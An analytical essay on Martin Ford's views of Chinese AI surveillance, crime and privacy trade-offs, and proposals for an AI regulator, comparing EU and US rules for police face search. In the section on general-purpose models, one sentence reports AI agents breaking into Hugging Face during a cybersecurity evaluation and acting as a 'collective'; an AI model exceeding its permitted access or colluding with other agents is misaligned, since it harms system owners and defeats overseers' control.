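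It is harder to show whether countries that buy China's surveillance equipment also adopt its political outlook. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in imports of the same technology from the United States. The purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but a government that is already becoming more repressive would be likely to buy such equipment anyway, so China may be meeting demand more than creating it.

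### How police data helps companies

Discussing Tesla's cars, Ford told Mason that "whoever owns lots of data will have an advantage" in AI. The point also applies to a government with millions of cameras.

The slides for *AI and the State in China* explain how the advantage could reach private firms. A police department collects video of faces from many angles and hires a company to analyze it. The company trains its algorithms on the video. If it can reuse the data or the trained algorithms, it can sell a better product to commercial customers, such as a chain of shops. The extra revenue lets it build better systems for the police, who collect more video.

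Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested this idea by identifying 7,837 facial recognition firms and searching 2,997,105 Chinese government contracts for their work. Because the police may hire the best firms, the economists compared police contracts in places with many surveillance cameras to those in places with few, rather than comparing firms with and without contracts. Both kinds of police contract bring in money and prestige, but those in places with many cameras bring much more data. Firms with these data-rich contracts went on to develop significantly more commercial software.

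*AI-tocracy* (2023), a companion study with Kao, added records of 9,267 episodes of unrest. Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The firms that won these contracts produced about 49% more software in the following two years than before.

This is good evidence that repression and innovation can support each other, but it has some gaps. The economists counted software products, which is a poor measure of quality. Police forces with more cameras may also differ in other ways, such as how well they choose suppliers. The finding also concerns facial recognition, where the police own exactly the data that companies need. Video of pedestrians is much less useful for a chatbot, which learns mostly from text. The economists' results therefore do not support the common belief, described in WIRED's *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*,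 that China will outstrip the West in AI generally because the West insists on privacy.

### Refusing government work

The feedback makes a dilemma that Clegg credits Ford with raising harder to resolve. If American AI workers refuse projects whose politics they dislike, the United States could fall behind a country whose engineers don't have that choice. Ford told Mason that the West "can't afford to fall behind China", partly for military reasons. The Belfer Center at Harvard has published a similar argument that the United States willingly forfeits some parts of the race because of its constitution and values.

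The standard case is Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage with AI. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Google also promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

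In early 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that endanger national security. OpenAI soon signed its own agreement with the Pentagon and said that it too had ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

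Ford's dilemma is real for some military work, where a rival's better weapon is a direct threat, but it is much weaker for domestic surveillance. An engineer who declines to help the government track its own citizens does not make the country easier to attack. The country loses at most the commercial benefit that Beraja and his colleagues measured, and a government could get some of that benefit by sharing less sensitive data, such as weather or traffic records. Engineers therefore have reason to judge each project by its use, much as Ford wants governments to regulate applications rather than research.

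### Crime and its price

Ford sees a possible benefit for China's citizens. According to the Irish Times, he concedes that crime rates "collapse" under AI surveillance and that the trade-off might be worth considering. New Books Network's *Surveillance State*, on a 2022 book by the journalists Josh Chin and Liza Lin, similarly says that in China's prosperous heartland a little lost privacy "can feel like a small price to pay" for safer streets and better traffic. Commonweal's review of the same book agrees that surveillance has improved some lives in Hangzhou, but notes that the chapter on these benefits is the shortest.

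The word "collapse" goes beyond the evidence. Official figures show that murders in China roughly halved between 2000 and 2010, before modern facial recognition existed, so something else must have caused much of the decline. The best research on ordinary cameras comes mainly from Britain and the United States. In 2019, Eric Piza and colleagues combined 40 years of studies and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and they found no significant effect on violent crime.

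AI might do better, because it can identify the person on the recording. In a 2024 study of 268 American cities, Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues linked police use of facial recognition to lower rates of murder and other serious violence. But cities that adopt the technology early may also police differently in other ways, and even a real effect in the United States would not show that tracking everyone works better than searching for suspects after a crime.

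In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces with live cameras and made 962 arrests, or about one for every 3,000 faces. The cameras compared passersby with a watchlist of wanted people, and the police deleted the data of those who did not match. A Londoner might reasonably accept that loss of privacy. A system that kept every face and location might catch more criminals, but it would also give the police a record of who attended each protest or visited each clinic.

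Crime statistics also leave out harm by the state, such as the detention of innocent people in camps in Xinjiang. The people who benefit from safer streets are often not the people harmed, so an average gain in safety is not enough to judge whether the trade-off is fair.

### Surveillance in the West

Ford said of Chinese tracking, "We certainly don't want that here." A few years earlier, in OODA Loop's *What If You Could Know What The Designers Of Our AI-Enabled Future Think?*, he had called it "probably inevitable" that the technologies deployed in China would have some impact in the West. That prediction has held up better than his hope of avoiding such tracking, but most of the technology did not have to come from China because Western companies built their own. An Associated Press investigation in 2025 found that American companies had also helped to build China's.

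US immigration enforcement now combines many of the same elements. Cushing and Masnick, who write for the website Techdirt, describe a leaked list of tools available across Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in July 2026. The list includes facial recognition apps and smartphone location data. One app, Mobile Fortify, lets an officer point a phone at someone in the street and search government photographs for their face. ICE is also a Clearview customer. In 2025, the State Department began using AI to review the social media accounts of foreign students whose visas it might revoke.

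The location data often comes from advertising. When an app shows an ad, it may send the phone's location and an advertising ID to many companies that bid for the space. Data brokers collect and sell these records. A buyer can list the phones that were inside a building and see where each one is at night, which usually reveals the owner's address. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but federal agencies have argued that they may buy similar data without one.

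In Europe, Hungary came closest to what Ford feared. In March 2025 its parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including the Budapest Pride march. Huge crowds marched anyway in June, and the police later said they would not punish those who attended.

Western governments still lack a single system that links everyone's face, movements and purchases, and their citizens can sue, protest and vote. Language models could weaken one practical safeguard, the cost of paying people to read everything a government collects. An agency that already buys location data and runs facial recognition searches could use AI to combine the results into a file on each person, without a national network of cameras.

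## The regulation Ford favors

Ford wants governments to set up a specialist agency for AI. Talking to Mason, he compared it to the US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Medicines Agency. He told The Irish Times that specialist authorities, rather than politicians in Congress, should regulate AI, as they do financial markets. The book's main policy is a universal basic income, according to Garbarino, whose review doesn't mention the agency.

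Others now make the same comparison. Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, reported in October that one of the scientists known as godfathers of AI wanted governments to approach it like medicine or aviation. But the regulators Ford names work in very different ways. A drug company must prove its product safe and effective before selling it. The FAA certifies aircraft designs, licenses pilots and can ground a fleet. Financial regulators mostly let firms sell what they like if the firms disclose the risks, and punish fraud afterward. A company might need permission to sell a new face search tool under a medicines model, but might only have to disclose its risks under a financial one. In his interviews, Ford doesn't specify which model he would choose, what the agency's budget and penalties would be, or whether it would have any power over the police.

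### Experts, audits and national rules

Ford favors regulation by experts because the subject is difficult. He told OODA Loop that citizens should expect their government to understand privacy, algorithmic bias and the use of AI in weapons. Senator Michael Bennet, who proposed a federal commission for digital platforms, made a similar argument on the podcast Technically Optimistic. He said Congress had created agencies such as the FDA, the US drug regulator, after recognizing that it could not regulate new technology itself. An agency can also revise a technical standard faster than a legislature can amend a law.

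The agency Ford favors would still have to find experts. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, found "alarmingly low" capacity when he evaluated how federal agencies were carrying out an order to list their uses of AI. He warned in The Regulatory Review's *Risk Identification in AI Regulation* that agencies will not regulate AI effectively if red tape keeps them from hiring technologists. Even with experts on staff, an engineer can calculate every measure of fairness in the COMPAS dispute but has no special authority to choose between them. Legislators would have to make that choice or knowingly hand it to the agency.

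Ford wants audits to check whether AI treats people fairly in practice. New York City has tried this with hiring software. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools must have an independent auditor compare how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, and must publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit reports from only 18. The law lets each employer judge whether its tool plays a large enough part in decisions to need an audit, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law. An agency with the power to inspect companies' records could find out, which is a good argument for combining audits with a regulator, as Ford proposes.

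He would like global standards eventually, but he expects rules to start at the national level because countries don't trust each other. His example is the United Nations effort to ban autonomous weapons. He told Mason that the United States, Russia and China had all refused to go along because each feared that a rival would cheat. In November 2026, governments agreed in Geneva to start drafting rules but left open whether they would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's report, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Police software is an easier case for national action, since a country that restrains its own police loses little if another country does not.

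### What powers the agency might hold

The lawyer Andrew Tutt had already proposed such an agency in detail in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). This federal body would sort algorithms into classes and set standards for their performance, design and legal liability. It could require companies to disclose how their systems work. It could also require pre-market approval for certain complex and dangerous algorithms. To get approval, a company would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and that the company had taken satisfactory measures against harmful misuse. Ford does not mention this plan in his interviews with Mason and The Irish Times, and it goes well beyond what he told them.

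Tutt thinks that lawsuits and criminal trials cannot adequately regulate machine learning because its failures are hard to predict or explain. His examples include Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. Its engineers could suggest several reasons for the mistake but did not really know why it happened. Bias is also hard to challenge in court, because rejected job applicants rarely learn that software was responsible and so have no reason to sue.

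Tutt's possible scale for classifying algorithms ranks them by complexity, which fits Ford's concerns badly because a simple formula can do as much harm as a neural network. A formula that uses only a defendant's age and previous convictions is easy to understand, but someone it wrongly labels dangerous may still go to jail. Ford's idea of regulating algorithms by use would cover both simple formulas and neural networks.

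Other writers have proposed weaker agencies. In 2014, the law professor Ryan Calo published *The case for a federal robotics commission* with Brookings. He explained in Scientific American's *Why We Need a Federal Agency on Robotics* that the commission might advise existing regulators, such as the FAA on drones and the FDA on robotic medical devices. Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) proposed voluntary certification. Companies with a certificate would face limited liability in court, and those without one would be strictly liable for the harm their systems caused.

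Some critics doubt that a single agency makes sense. Seamans argues in *Artificial Intelligence is on the March. But is Government Ready?* that AI is a tool used across many industries, so an AI agency would have no clear domain. Issues in Science and Technology's *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* quotes a Stanford panel that called attempts to regulate AI in general "misguided" because the risks differ so much between fields. Ford's comparison of AI to electricity supports these critics, since no country has one regulator for everything that runs on electricity. The FDA already reviews medical AI, and it understands hospitals better than a new agency would.

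However, no federal regulator reviews the software that local police buy, so if AI were left to existing agencies, that software would still go unreviewed. A sensible compromise would keep medical AI with the FDA and give the new agency the applications that no agency covers, plus a laboratory that other regulators could use.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, published a broader objection to Calo's commission, that new agencies slow innovation and so deprive the public of better and safer products. This objection is somewhat persuasive even for someone who cares mainly about bias, because if an algorithm would make fairer bail decisions than judges do, delaying its approval would keep people in jail unnecessarily.

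### A face search for sale to the police

The following example is based on Ford's statements and Tutt's list of powers, but neither of them describes this case. Suppose a company wants to sell police a program that searches ten million mugshots and driver's license photographs.

The agency would test the program on the kind of pictures that police really have, including dark and blurry ones. The testers would count how often the program missed a person who was in the gallery, and how often it returned a stranger when the person was not there. They would calculate both rates separately for each group.

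The agency could, for example, let the program return a stranger in at most 0.1% of searches for people who aren't in the database, whatever their group. That limit would have ruled out the low threshold that British police chose for the Police National Database.

Enforcing the cap takes many searches. When a test of n searches produces no errors, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the agency therefore needs:

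3/n = 0.001, so n = 3,000

The agency therefore needs 3,000 searches without an error for each group it wants to protect, including combinations such as Black women, and more if any errors occur.

Approval would have to cover both the software and its threshold, or police could loosen the threshold afterward, as British forces did. Approval would also have to expire when the company changed the algorithm. *Op-ed*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a proposal by Ho and three colleagues that includes recertification after such changes and stronger audit powers.

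Testing the software alone would miss the mistakes that officers make with it. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues that regulators should examine an AI tool together with the institution that uses it, including whether anyone can question its output. For instance, the agency could give detectives lists of only innocent people and see how many they would arrest.

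If the product failed, the agency could forbid its sale. It could also ban versions that always return a fixed number of faces, or approve the product only for departments that require independent evidence before an arrest. Detroit's police accepted such a rule in 2024, when the city settled Robert Williams's lawsuit.

### The same product under European law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is close to Ford's idea of regulating applications. It exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that build face databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or security footage, so the company could not use a gallery like Clearview's. The Act also bars police from identifying people in public in real time, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, police need a national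 law that allows it and approval from a judge or an independent authority.

Comparing faces in recorded footage with mugshots is legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk. The seller must check its data for bias, document the system's accuracy, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment before sale. This assessment resembles Tutt's pre-market approval. Police must generally get authorization for each search within 48 hours, though not when they are first trying to identify a suspect from evidence of a crime. Software for screening job applicants or assessing a defendant's risk of reoffending also counts as high-risk.

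These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. So in December 2026, the company's product is subject to the bans but not to the Act's accuracy requirements. Data protection law also applies, and it allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary.

### The same product in the United States

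No federal statute specifically governs police face searches. Reason's *Debate* describes a 2021 bill that would have stopped federal agencies from acquiring or using biometric surveillance, but Congress never passed it. A White House memorandum from April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, but it allows them to waive the requirement and does not bind local police. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a seller that lies about its software, though a seller that makes no claims about bias is at less risk. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias.

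State laws vary widely. Washington requires companies that supply state and local agencies to let outsiders test their software for accuracy and unfair differences between groups. Maryland limits police searches to certain crimes and does not let a match alone justify an arrest. In Virginia, local police may use only an algorithm that scored at least 98% for true positives in a NIST test, with minimal variation between demographic groups. That score measures how often the software finds people who are in the gallery, but not how often it returns a stranger when the person sought isn't there, which is the error that endangers innocent people.

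San Francisco and Oakland prohibit their police from using the technology. The company could sell its product freely in one city, need a good test score in another and find no legal buyer in a third. Tutt wanted a federal agency partly to avoid such inconsistent rules. But while Congress did nothing, states and cities wrote the only binding limits on local police. A federal law that replaced those limits with a weak national standard would leave some people worse off.

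### When the government is the customer

A product regulator can stop a company from selling bad software, but it has much less influence over how the police use software it has allowed. Drug regulation has the same weakness. Once the FDA approves a drug for one illness, doctors may generally prescribe it for others. Similarly, a police department could buy face search software to solve burglaries and then use it to identify people at a protest.

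The remedy is to regulate the buyers of surveillance technology as well. Human Rights Watch (2019) recommended Oakland's surveillance oversight law as a model. Under the law, before a city agency acquires surveillance technology, it must explain publicly why it needs the technology, where it will use it and whether something less intrusive would work. The city council then holds a hearing and decides whether to approve the request. Regular audits check for misuse.

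This works only if police obey. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which restrict facial recognition, had asked neighboring departments to run searches for them. A federal agency would also have to withstand pressure from the government that created it. Tutt wanted the agency he proposed to be politically independent, but President Trump fired two FTC commissioners in March 2025, so writing independence into law may not secure it. Courts and elected councils would still have to restrain the police, so Ford's preference for specialists over politicians is hard to apply to surveillance.

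### When accuracy makes surveillance worse

Fixing bias can also make surveillance more effective. Scientific American's *Facial-Recognition Technology Needs More Regulation* warns that more accurate software could make anonymity impossible. A system that correctly recognized every Uyghur would pass a fairness test based on error rates, but it would also be a better tool for repression.

Accuracy rules can't replace limits on use, but they are still worth having, since false matches have put innocent people in jail. The EU's ban on scraped galleries applies no matter how accurate the search is. In 2021 the UN human rights office called for moratoriums on risky technologies such as real-time facial recognition until governments could ensure that their use would not violate human rights. Tutt's requirement to prevent harmful misuse could support similar limits, but only if the law counted loss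 of privacy as a harm. Laboratory tests can't determine how much surveillance a society wants. That is a question for voters and legislators, and Ford told OODA Loop that open societies need to discuss it.

### Models without a fixed use

Ford told Mason that he was not "advocating for regulating or limiting research into artificial intelligence", because he thinks AI will be indispensable for solving problems such as climate change. General-purpose models make it hard to separate research from use, because a developer can train one before anyone knows how customers will use it, and it can cause harm before it has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Think people hate AI now?* (Jackson et al., 2026) reported that the agents had worked as a "collective". New state laws therefore regulate developers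 as well as uses. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These laws still leave companies free to train new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government power to block risky training. Dean Ball, lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, had told Wiblin in September 2025 that most such proposals were premature and that he preferred technical defenses and private governance. Ford's distinction between research and use still works for police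 software and hiring tools, but it is much weaker for the most powerful models, because he drew it when he thought human-level AI was decades away.

### Keeping pace with China

Ford wants more regulation, but he also wants more investment in AI so that the West does not fall behind China. These positions might conflict if he did not distinguish between research and its applications. If rules cover only sensitive uses, laboratories can work at full speed while a police department waits for approval. Stopping an American city from buying a biased face-search system does not delay a new chip or a military drone.

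The separation is incomplete because strict limits on police video would deny American firms some of the commercial benefit that Beraja and his colleagues measured in China, though mainly in facial recognition.

China itself regulates applications of AI. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, partly to enforce censorship, but exempt research and internal systems that the public cannot use. Chinese companies have still built strong models under those rules, which suggests that a country can restrict applications of AI and still compete.

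A power to block training would be different because it would delay research itself. If the United States used it alone, Chinese developers could catch up or move ahead. If both countries agreed to use it, each would worry that the other was training in secret, the fear Ford blamed for the failure to ban autonomous weapons.
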